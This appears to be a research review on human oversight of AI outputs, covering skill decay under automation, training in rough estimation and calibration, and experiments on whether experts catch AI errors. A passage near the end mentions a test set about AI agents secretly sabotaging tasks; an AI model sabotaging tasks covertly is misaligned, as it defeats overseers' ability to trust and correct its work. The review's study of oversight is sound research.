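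Practising with AI can also improve people's later work without it. In *Learning Not Cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. The AI group put in less effort but wrote better letters when they later worked without the tool, including the next day. Showing people an AI-written example worked about as well as letting them practise with the tool. These results may differ from those for mathematics because a good cover letter shows most of what a learner needs to imitate, while the answer to a mathematics problem shows much less of how to reach it.

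These experiments lasted from about an hour to a few weeks and measured learning. They don't show whether a person who already has a skill will lose it after years of using AI.

### Pilots' manual and cognitive skills

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than most other professionals. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised these skills.

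The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

Working out a rough answer is more like tracking an aircraft's position than handling its controls, so this result is discouraging for overseers. It suggests that someone can keep the physical routine of a job and lose track of what the numbers mean. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one stage of their career, so they could not measure how fast skills decayed. Faster decay of cognitive skills is a plausible explanation for the results, but some pilots may always have been weaker at the cognitive tasks.

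The link with mind-wandering also suggests that how well people keep a skill depends on what they think about while the automation runs, as well as on how much is automated. A pilot who keeps predicting what the aircraft will do next gets some practice even with the autopilot on, while an overseer who only approves an AI system's results gets very little.

### Would people notice their own decline?

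Macnamara, Berber and colleagues argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development without performers' awareness?* (2024) that AI may speed up the loss of skill among experts, slow its development among learners, and keep both groups from noticing. Overseers who can't tell that their skills are fading may not know to ask for training or check more carefully.

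The last part of the argument, and the most important for oversight, is that people may not notice their skill weakening, because they judge their ability partly by their results. A radiologist who works with a good AI system continues to get good results even if they contribute less and less to them. Their daily work doesn't show how well they would do alone, so they may find out only when the system fails and they need the skill.

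This theoretical paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. A good deal of evidence supports its general claim that people lose skills they don't use. But when the paper appeared, researchers had hardly tested whether AI makes this happen faster than other causes of disuse, and the endoscopy results since then are mixed.

Some evidence suggests that learners misjudge the effect. In the Turkish experiment, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less. However, they were new to the material, and an expert with decades of working alone might judge better. Dahmani and Bohbot's drivers may be another example, but 13 people are too few to establish this. Those who used GPS more declined more on some tests without rating their sense of direction any lower, though the self-ratings had not matched performance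 well to begin with.

Researchers could test Macnamara and colleagues' argument directly by having experts predict their scores before working without AI, then repeating the test after the experts have used AI for months. If the argument is right, actual scores will fall over those months while the predictions stay much the same. Overconfidence alone would not support it, because many people overrate themselves without using AI.

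## Can rough estimation be taught?

To estimate the number of primary-school teachers in a city of a million people, an overseer has to know roughly what share of residents are of primary-school age and how many pupils there are per teacher. They have to see how to combine these facts, and then do the arithmetic. If they get 4,000, they also need some idea of how far off that might be, or they won't know whether to object to a report of 8,000.

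Teachers and researchers usually work on one or two of these abilities at a time.

| Part of the skill | Typical training | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing reference quantities | Memorise a few well-chosen figures | Estimate similar quantities that were not in the lesson |
| Choosing a decomposition | Study solved problems, then split up new ones | Solve an unfamiliar problem and explain the steps |
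| Approximate arithmetic | Practise rounding, powers of ten and unit conversion | Calculate without a calculator, often against the clock |
| Judging one's own uncertainty | Give ranges or probabilities and find out how often they were right | Give ranges for new quantities and count how many contain the true value |

People don't seem to get better at estimating just by spending more years at school. *Junior high school students' length estimation skills and use of strategies* (2025) reports that 335 pupils were only moderately good at estimating the lengths of everyday objects, and that those in higher grades did no better than those in lower ones.

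### Learning a few reference numbers

In *Understanding and Improving Real-world Quantitative Estimation*, Brown and Siegler (1991) tested whether learning some numbers helps people estimate others. They asked 24 university students to estimate the populations of 99 countries. The students then studied the true populations of 24 of those countries and estimated all 99 again. For the 75 countries they had not studied, their typical error fell by 48%, from 20.9 million people to 10.9 million. No comparison group estimated twice without studying, so some of the improvement could have come from the second try.

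The students hardly improved at ranking the countries by population. The correlation between their ranking and the true one rose from 0.40 to 0.43, which could easily be chance. They had learned the normal range of populations, but not where a particular country falls within it.

Knowing the range that a quantity usually falls in is enough to catch many large errors. Suppose a report gives Malaysia's population as 340 million, about the same as that of the United States, instead of about 34 million. A reader who knows that very few countries have that many people has a reason to check.

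A badly chosen set of numbers can mislead people. In a second experiment, Brown and Siegler gave some students figures that fitted the common mistaken belief that European countries are large and Asian ones small. These students got worse at ranking the other countries, while students who saw figures that contradicted the belief got better.

In a later experiment with the same method, the improvement in people's estimates for countries they had not studied was as large after four months as on the first day, even though they had forgotten the populations they had learned.

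*Fostering Students’ Measurement Estimation Skills in a Digital Teaching-Learning Environment* (Peters, Prediger and Weiss, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 310 fifth-graders in 14 classes. In two 45-minute lessons, some classes listed familiar weights to use as reference quantities, such as a one-kilogram milk carton, and learned four ways to estimate an unknown weight from them. Pupils could compare the object directly with a familiar one, work out how many cartons would balance it, split it into parts, or find one heavier object and one lighter one. The control classes had lessons on converting units of weight.

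In a study by Peters and colleagues, knowledge of reference weights rose by about 1.5 standard deviations (Cohen's d) in the classes that learned to estimate. Accuracy rose much less, by 0.56 and 0.69 in two versions of the lessons, compared with 0.28 in the control classes.

Even after the lessons, pupils earned less than half of the available points for accuracy. But the marking was stricter than a sanity check requires. In the open questions, an estimate within 25% of the true weight earned three points, and one that was double the true weight earned half a point. Estimates that are off by a factor of two can still expose most tenfold errors. The second test came soon after the lessons, so the trial can't show whether pupils kept what they had learned.

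### When does splitting a problem help?

Fermi estimation works well only if people know the parts better than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested this in *Judgmental Decomposition* with 280 people and ten quantities. They randomly assigned participants either to guess each quantity directly or to estimate parts that the researchers had chosen.

The table shows the factor by which the typical estimate was wrong. A value of 2 means the estimate was double or half the true figure.

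| Quantity (for the US unless stated) | True value | Direct guess | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
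| Athletic shoes made per year, in pairs | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Men's trousers made per year, in pairs | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting the problem greatly improved the estimates of the country's area, its car accidents and the world's wheat. For the other three large quantities, the differences were small enough to be chance. The typical estimate of car accidents went from being off by a factor of 93, which is too inaccurate to notice a tenfold error, to being off by a factor of 1.9, which is usually accurate enough.

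When people estimated the number of immigrants from Argentina, splitting the problem into parts made the typical error almost ten times worse. They were as unsure of each part as they were of the total, and their errors added up instead of cancelling. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting a problem when people are very uncertain about the total, especially if it is a very large number, and guessing the total directly otherwise.

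The participants did not have to find the parts themselves, so the experiment shows that a good decomposition can help, but not that people can come up with one. An organisation whose overseers check the same kinds of figures every week could avoid this problem by giving them a ready-made decomposition for each kind.

### Teaching groups to split a problem

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, studied people who had to choose the parts themselves. In their first study, 500 people in Argentina each answered eight estimation questions alone, then discussed four of them in online groups of four. Each group had five minutes per question to try to agree on an answer.

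One question was how many steps there are inside the Obelisk in Buenos Aires (the answer is 206). Some groups shared their first guesses and settled on a number in between. Another group compared the monument with a building of about 20 floors. One member suggested ten steps per floor, another thought 15 was more realistic, and they agreed on 250.

Ten trained raters read the conversations and scored how much each group had relied on decomposition. Groups with higher scores tended to make smaller errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). These groups had not been more accurate before the discussion, and longer conversations did not reliably lead to better answers.

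Study 2 tested whether decomposition caused the improvement. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues randomly assigned 60 groups of four to watch one of two short videos before their discussions. One video told the groups to split the problem into smaller estimates and calculate the answer from those. The other told them to share their first guesses and combine them however they liked.

The groups that split the problem made smaller errors (d = 0.26, p = 0.04). If the errors followed a bell curve, a difference of this size would mean a randomly chosen answer from these groups had about a 57% chance of being closer to the truth than one from the other groups. The video changed the conversations much more than the results. Raters who didn't know which video a group had seen gave much higher scores for decomposition to the groups told to decompose (d = 1.06).

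In Study 3, all 160 participants learned the method. Half used it in groups of four, and the other half used it alone, typing their reasoning into an empty chat room. Everyone then answered the questions again individually. On the questions they had worked through, error fell by 0.69 standard deviations among people who had worked in groups and by 0.28 among those who had worked alone.

The smaller improvement is more relevant to an overseer who works alone, but it may have come from the five extra minutes of thought rather than from the method. Study 3 had no comparison group that thought about the questions alone for the same length of time without learning to decompose them.

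Groups may have gained more from decomposition than individuals did because their members corrected each other. Group members used phrases such as "too much" or "better" more often than people working alone, and people in conversations with more of these phrases later made smaller errors. Correction doesn't explain why decomposition worked better than combining guesses, because such phrases were about equally common after both videos in Study 2. An overseer working alone has nobody to question their assumptions, such as ten steps per floor.

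Two features of the experiments limit what they show about overseers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues discarded answers very far from the typical answer to a question, so their results provide little evidence about whether the method prevents wild estimates. They also tested people in the same session as the short video, which could have reminded them to use abilities they already had, and nobody checked whether they still split up problems a month later.

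### Courses in arithmetic and number sense

Approximate arithmetic often needs very little calculation. *Estimation techniques for arithmetic* gives the example of someone who adds ten prices, each below $1.00, and gets $110.40. The total can't be more than $10, so the person must have entered at least one number wrong.

Larger numbers take more technique. Loretan, Delaval and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding of Size and Scale and Order-of-Magnitude Reasoning in Secondary Science*, describe an eight-week course for students aged 15 and 16, with 15 hours of lessons. In one exercise, students calculate the number of seconds in a year by separating each number from its power of ten:

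365 × 24 × 3,600 = (3.65 × 2.4 × 3.6) × 10²⁺¹⁺³ ≈ 30 × 10⁶, or 30 million.

Some classes studied worked examples, which are solved problems with every step explained, and had to explain the reasoning themselves. Other classes had the same teachers and content but practised on ordinary problems. On a test of basic numeracy, units and scales, the average score rose from 39% to 52% with worked examples and from 35% to 38% with ordinary practice. The researchers did not assign students at random, but a clear difference remained after they adjusted for earlier grades and test scores (d = 0.61).

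The ordinary practice seems to have achieved very little in 15 hours of lessons. If adults respond the same way, overseers may gain much less from solving a collection of Fermi problems than from seeing how an experienced estimator works through a few.

Students who learned from worked examples also did better on an unfamiliar task, making a national debt of two trillion euros understandable to the public (d = 0.59). This is encouraging because, as Loretan and colleagues note, many earlier studies found that students failed to apply estimation skills to new problems.

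Fermi problems are popular in teaching, and a review by Ärlebäck and Albarracín found signs that they can support critical thinking, problem solving and mathematical modelling. But according to Loretan and colleagues, the review found no study that had explicitly investigated whether learning with Fermi problems makes people better at estimating.

Knowing a number doesn't mean people will use it sensibly either. Loretan and colleagues cite a study in which 75% of first-year chemistry students, after a general chemistry course, thought that a line of carbon atoms across a printed full stop would contain 6 × 10²³ atoms, which is the number in 12 grams of carbon.

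Markovits, Hershkowitz and Bruckheimer, in *Number Sense and Nonsense*, tried to teach pupils to question implausible answers. They told pupils in grades 6 and 7 that a ten-year-old boy was 1.5 metres tall and asked how tall he would be at 20. About a third answered three metres. When the researchers asked whether a man could be three metres tall, the pupils said no, so they had the knowledge to reject their answer but had not used it.

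The researchers wrote a short teaching unit on estimation and reasonable answers. In one question, pupils had to say how long a bath takes to empty with two outlets open, if one alone empties it in ten minutes and the other alone in four. The answer must be less than four minutes, but pupils added the times, multiplied them or took the average. Only 36% of pupils who had not taken the unit gave a reasonable answer. After the unit, 85% did so on a similar question.

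Pupils also had to work out how many books each of six libraries would get from a delivery of 188. The share who gave fractions of a book fell from 34% to 3%. Markovits and colleagues report that pupils learned to examine the numbers in their answers critically. That skill is closer to an overseer's job than accurate estimation is. But the pupils were checking their own work, on questions much like those they had just practised.

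### Knowing how far to trust an estimate

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Suppose an overseer gives ranges for 20 quantities and is 90% sure of each one. If they are well calibrated, about 18 of the ranges will contain the true value. If only 10 do, the overseer is overconfident and should give wider ranges.

An overseer needs to be able to judge how precise their own estimates are in order to decide how large a mismatch justifies an objection. If their estimates are less precise than they think, they will object to too many correct answers.

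Trainers usually teach calibration by having people give many ranges or probabilities and then showing them the true answers. The order of estimates may also matter, since people in one experiment were less overconfident when they had to give a single best estimate before giving a range.

In forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years, training that lasted less than an hour improved the accuracy of people's probability forecasts by 6% to 11%. The training covered calibration and other techniques, such as looking for comparable past cases, so calibration may account for only part of the gain. Participants were also forecasting political events, which is a fairly different task from checking a staffing figure.

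*Estimation 101*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, points out that people learn more about the world if they estimate a number before looking it up. For example, someone might estimate Iceland's population from its area and Germany's population density, and get about 24 million. When they find that the true figure is about 400,000, they learn that Iceland is far emptier than Germany and get a sense of how much to trust such estimates.

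Good calibration is not enough to catch errors. A well-calibrated person who knows nothing about schools might say that a city of a million people has between 500 and 500,000 teachers. That range contains both 4,000 and 40,000, so the person could not use it to catch a tenfold error.

### Do trained estimators catch other people's errors?

Most of these studies measured how well people estimate when asked to. An overseer is given a finished answer, often without being asked for an estimate. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether teaching people to make rough estimates helps them catch more wrong AI outputs. More numerate students were more suspicious of a rigged calculator, but that study included no training.

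Even specialists in estimation can overlook an absurd number. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that a 1975 paper Armstrong co-wrote reported that people had sent 66.5 billion cards to a Philadelphia radio station, when the correct figure was 66.5 million. The misprint implied more than 300 cards for every person in the United States, but the researchers missed it when they proofread the paper, and other papers later cited the figure without question.

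*Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016) comes closest to a direct test, but it gave readers help instead of training. In three randomised online experiments with more than 3,200 people, the researchers added short comparisons to numbers from news articles, using ratios, ranks or different units. For a city's 40,000 teachers, the comparison might be one teacher for every 25 residents. The comparisons made readers better at detecting numbers that the researchers had altered and at estimating quantities they had not read about.

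This suggests that a suitable reference quantity can help people catch errors if they have it in front of them. It doesn't show that overseers would think of the comparison themselves after a course.

Researchers who test error detection also have to watch for imagined errors. In *Numbers in News Articles*, Appelman ran an experiment with 300 readers and found that several struggled to recognise mathematical errors in the articles they had read. Readers who thought they had seen errors rated an article's quality lower, whether or not the errors were real. A course that only made overseers more suspicious could similarly lead them to underrate AI outputs that contain no errors.

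### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could randomly assign people who review figures at work to one of two courses of equal length. One would teach reference quantities, decomposition, approximate arithmetic and calibration. The other would cover the kinds of mistakes AI systems make. Both groups would then know that AI outputs might be wrong, but only the first would have learned to estimate.

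Each participant would then review 20 short AI-written reports and accept, correct or reject the main figure in each. Eighteen of the figures would be correct, because people who find mistakes often soon start looking for more. Of the other two, one would be wrong by a factor of ten and the other by a factor chosen at random from 1.5, 2, 4 and 100. Half of the wrong figures should be too low, since people who underestimate large numbers would find those harder to notice. Participants would also have to say what was wrong with any figure they rejected.

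The sizes of the errors people catch after a course would help to show why it had worked. Suppose a course reduces the spread of people's log errors from 0.60 to 0.45, and the trained and untrained groups both wrongly reject 4.6% of correct figures. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, the share of tenfold errors caught would rise from 37% to 59%, but the share of doubled figures caught would rise only from 7% to 10%. If the trained group instead caught more errors of every size but also rejected more correct figures, the course would probably have made them more suspicious without making them better at estimating.

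If each person were given one tenfold error, an experiment would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 37% to 59%. If only half of the trained people used what they had learned, the difference would shrink to 11 percentage points, and each group would need about 315 people. A small experiment could therefore miss a useful effect.

Six months later, both groups would review a new set of reports, some on subjects from the course and some on other subjects. They would also estimate a separate set of quantities without seeing any AI output. If the trained group no longer estimated better than the other group, its members would need regular practice. If they still estimated better but caught no more errors, more lessons in estimation would be unlikely to help, and their employer would do better to change how they review reports.

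## Do experts catch AI errors that non-experts miss?

Overseers sometimes have to check answers in fields they know nothing about, where they can look things up but can't make even a rough estimate. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how much looking things up helps.

In one study, researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then read an AI system's answer with its reasoning, recorded a new probability, searched online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final probability. The AI was GPT-4-0613, a 2023 model much weaker than today's. It answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly, but participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time,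 but not all of the time".

After about 16 hours of research each, participants were right 73% to 74% of the time on average. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 75%.

The research also made participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. One participant wrongly decided that a piece of hearsay evidence was admissible because it met several exceptions, and saw nothing that pointed to the correct answer. Another struggled to understand a legal question and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

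Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. But rising confidence does not prove bias. Suppose a search exposes 30% of the AI's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the AI is right rises from 75% to 81%. An unbiased person should then become slightly more confident, even when the AI is wrong. People err when their confidence rises much more than this after a search that had little chance of finding the mistake.

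The searches in this experiment probably had little chance of helping. Half of the participants received AI-written suggestions about what to look up, and these did not improve their scores. Experts read the suggestions for the 12 questions that the AI got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recording a probability before seeing the AI's answer did not protect participants either. On a typical question, they initially gave the right answer about a 54% chance, close to a coin toss. Someone who has guessed between two Lojban sentences has no reason to object to whichever one the AI picks, unlike an official who expects a city to have 4,000 teachers and is told it has 40,000.

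A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes ten more people who did the research without seeing the AI's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing a mostly correct answer may help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. However, people were not assigned to this small group at random, so the top two may have been unusually good researchers.

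The longer version also reports an earlier experiment in which 192 people questioned an even older model, GPT-3.5, in a chat. Each person had four questions, and the AI's initial answer was wrong on one of them. People reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI initially got wrong, but they also got about 100 of the 576 that it initially got right wrong. They scored 71% overall, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

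In 20 of the 72 successes, the AI supported the right answer during the chat, so these owed little to the person. Only one person reported already knowing the answer. In 40 cases, people got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. These methods may not work on a newer model that gives the same wrong answer however people phrase the question.

People with higher numeracy scores did slightly better in this experiment (correlation 0.25), but numeracy was not a significant predictor in the researchers' fuller statistical models. The questions were about law, medicine and language, so skill with numbers could not have helped much.

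### Answering what you know and accepting the rest

An earlier experiment gave more hopeful results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

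The experiment used MMLU, which contains exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about a story of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the whole story. The results for each test came from four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person on each test who did far better than the others without the AI, because they wanted to study people who lacked the necessary knowledge.

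Recchia and colleagues later analysed the chat transcripts. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. This suggests they may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer on the rest. If so, they could have beaten the AI without recognising a mistake in its reasoning.

Hard questions could also explain the pattern in the transcripts, since they could have led people both to send more messages and to make more mistakes, even if questioning the AI was useful. On QuALITY, the number of messages was not related to accuracy. People could hardly have already known the answers to questions about a story they had no time to read, so something other than prior knowledge must explain the improvement on that test.

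The strategy can work well with a weak AI. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and accepts the AI's answer on the other 60%. If the AI is right 60% of the time on both kinds of question, the person scores

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76,

or 76%, which is 16 points better than the AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the person scores 97%, an improvement of only two points.

In both cases, the person still corrects 40% of the AI's errors. That share will fall if better models learn what people already know. If only a tenth of the AI's remaining errors are on questions the person can answer, the person corrects just that tenth, and the improvement shrinks to half a point. A person using this strategy never catches an error on a question they can't answer, however accurate the AI is.

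People also make mistakes about what they know. If the person in the example is right only 90% of the time when they think they know the answer, they score 93% with the AI that is right 95% of the time, which is worse than the 95% they would get by accepting all of its answers.

### Teachers who knew which answers were right

If people missed AI errors only because they lacked knowledge, they would correct an error once they had the information to recognise it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece that information.

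Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, scored 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the exercise deserved 8 and the score was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so it deserved 2 and the score was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had, though no AI had produced it. Teachers then gave the grade they thought the exercise deserved.

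Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one, which they call the grading fairness gap. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of three points. When the score was too harsh, the average gap was about 1.4 points for teachers who thought the score came from a colleague and about 1.6 points, or about 14% more, for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age, education and how strictly they usually graded, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%.

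Most of the gap therefore had nothing to do with AI. Teachers who thought they were reviewing a colleague's score were also off by 1.4 points on average, although they only had to count the correct answers. They may have hesitated to overrule a colleague, or the 5 may have anchored them.

When the score was too lenient, the gaps were about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, which is not a significant difference. This estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. But when the researchers analysed both groups together, the AI label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores.

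The reason is less clear. After grading, teachers rated the ability, fairness and other qualities of the human or AI grader that had given the score. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores. But they also report that teachers on average rated human graders as more able than AI graders, even when the score was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers might also have adjusted their ratings to justify the grade they had just given. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

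The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but no clear effect on other teachers. Megalokonomou says in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that the people who might seem most capable of using AI critically were the most likely to defer to a harsh AI grade. The paper's conclusion is more cautious because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap. The paper gives no strong reason to prefer older or less educated overseers.

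The experiment also differed from real grading. Each teacher graded one exercise, no student received the grade, and the reward was a donation of €0.50 to charity. Teachers might count more carefully if they had to explain a grade to a parent, but they might do worse if they had 30 exercises to mark and no list of correct answers.

### Radiologists who give the AI too little weight

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of an abnormality and sometimes without. The AI, an image classifier published in 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

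When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their own estimates moved closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. The AI helped when it predicted with high confidence that there was no abnormality, but when its predictions were uncertain, radiologists did worse than without it.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of evidence, where 1 is the correct weight. They gave 0.88 to their own reading and only 0.26 to the AI's. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, which means odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides enough new evidence to multiply those odds by ten. The odds should become 10 to 4, or a 71% chance. With the estimated weights, they become

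(1/4)^0.88 × 10^0.26 ≈ 0.54,

which is only a 35% chance.

If this had been the radiologists' only mistake, the AI would still have helped, because they would have moved their estimates in the right direction, but not far enough. Their second mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on one patient's scan and puts the chance of the abnormality at 50%, while an AI that analysed the same shadow puts it at 30%. The AI's estimate may be a reason for the radiologist to be less worried, because it is a lower estimate based on the same shadow. But a radiologist who treats it as a separate piece of evidence will become more worried, because 30% is higher than the 10% rate among patients.

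The radiologists' behaviour fits this description. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, but the researchers calculated that correct reasoning would have lowered them. An overseer whose rough estimate comes from the same table as the AI's figure could make a similar mistake by treating the agreement between the two as new evidence.

The patient's medical history, which the AI had not seen, made radiologists more accurate. It reduced the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4%. But because radiologists did a poor job of combining their own information with the AI's predictions, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it would be better to leave most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

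About 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the AI. A later analysis by Yu and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted which radiologists would improve. In a 2026 study by Martin, which the paper also cites, radiologists benefited more if they had a realistic view of their own accuracy. This fits the earlier point that overseers need to know how far to trust their own estimates.

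### Tutors who objected more often

These studies tested experts without comparing them with non-experts. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for instance because it recognised the student's effort. Their advice came from GPT-4-0613, an old model also used in the law and surgery experiment, and was right on 16 of every 20 examples. Participants also judged 20 examples without advice.

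The table shows how often each group gave the wrong answer. The figures with advice are averages over four ways of presenting it.

| Examples | Advice shown? | Tutors wrong | Lay people wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | No | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI wrong | Yes | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| AI right | No | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI right | Yes | 18.1% | 10.8% |

The tutors caught more of the AI's errors than the lay people did, about 30% compared with 20%. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, and since the AI was usually right, this lowered their accuracy more than catching the extra errors raised it. With advice, the tutors were right on about 72% of all examples and the lay people on about 75%. Both groups would have scored 80% by always agreeing with the AI.

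Signal detection theory can show whether the tutors were better at recognising errors or just more willing to object. Sensitivity, calculated from these averages, was about 0.4 in both groups. The tutors therefore had a lower threshold for rejecting advice but were no better at telling good advice from bad.

A lower threshold for rejecting the AI's judgements can still be the right choice. For every 100 examples, the tutors caught about two more of the AI's 20 errors than the lay people did, but also rejected about six more of its 80 correct judgements. The tutors' threshold would therefore be better if missing an error did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct judgement. Missing an error could easily be that harmful when checking drug doses, but probably isn't when checking compliments to students.

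The tutors may not have been experts at this task. Without advice, they were right about 70% of the time, and the lay people about 71%. Everyone had received a short lesson on effective praise before starting, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. The experiment shows that professional training can make people more willing to disagree with an AI, but it can't show what happens when the professionals know more than lay people.

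The rows without advice show that people working alone also made mistakes on about half of the examples that the AI got wrong, so much of the problem was lack of knowledge. Advice raised the error rate on these examples by 18 percentage points for tutors and 26 for lay people. Only this increase is clearly due to the AI, because people would have made the other mistakes without it.

### Where people are right and the AI is wrong

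People can improve on an AI only where they are right and it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens by comparing GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, with more than 420 lay people on questions about facts, specialist subjects, long texts and deception.

On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time. Several people answered each question, and their most common answer was right 49.9% of the time. The AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the questions, which is more than a quarter of the AI's errors. Someone who always knew which answer to choose could have raised the score to almost 78%.

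Nobody knew whether to choose the AI's answer or the human's, so the researchers tried several rules that used the AI's answer when its confidence was high and the human's when it was low. The best rule scored 69.3%, only 0.4 points better than the AI alone, and the experiment was too small to show that this improvement was real. The AI's confidence was a poor predictor of whether its answer was right, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance.

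The researchers then showed people the AI's two most likely answers on the questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But most of the improvement came from people learning the right answer from the AI. They gained 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance.

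Deception was the most promising area for human judgement. On Hidden Agenda, a set of 60 questions, people got 50 right and the AI got 49, but they did well on different questions. People tended to notice attempts at social manipulation, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats. In another set, about AI agents secretly sabotaging tasks, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI noticed sabotage hidden in routine operations.

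Xu and colleagues did not study specialists, but they expect that experts could produce quite different results on questions that need specialist knowledge, such as advanced science. Better models would probably make fewer errors for anyone to catch, but the study tested only one model.

An organisation could use such differences by giving overseers only the parts of a task that they judge well, but it would have to divide the task carefully. When Xu and colleagues had the AI split questions into smaller ones and gave people the ones it was unsure about, accuracy on the AI's low-confidence questions rose by 25 points for long stories but did not improve for deception. The AI had split one conversation into questions about gardening, with none about whether the other party was behaving suspiciously.

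### Knowledge, attention, trust and willingness to overrule

Suppose an official approves an AI-generated report that lists 40,000 teachers in a city of a million people. The official may not have known enough to notice the error, may not have looked at the figure, may have trusted the AI over their own judgement, or may have seen the error and signed anyway. The right remedy depends on which of these happened.

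Knowledge is the easiest to test, because you can ask the official for an estimate without showing them the report. Lack of knowledge explains the results with law, surgery and Lojban well, since people started out close to guessing, but it doesn't explain the results with the Greek teachers well, because they had a list of the correct answers.

Someone could test the official's attention by asking afterwards what the report said about teachers. Goulas and colleagues could similarly have asked how many of the student's five answers were correct. Without such a question, a teacher who skipped the list looks the same as one who read it and deferred to the AI. Teachers who saw the AI label may also have read the list less carefully, so the label's effect may not come from trust alone.

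Changing the label on an identical answer is a good way to test whether its source matters, but it does not measure trust directly. What people say about their trust can also be misleading. The Greek teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, yet they changed harsh scores less when the scores were labelled as coming from AI. Only 16% of the radiologists said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate, yet as a group they gave its evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have.

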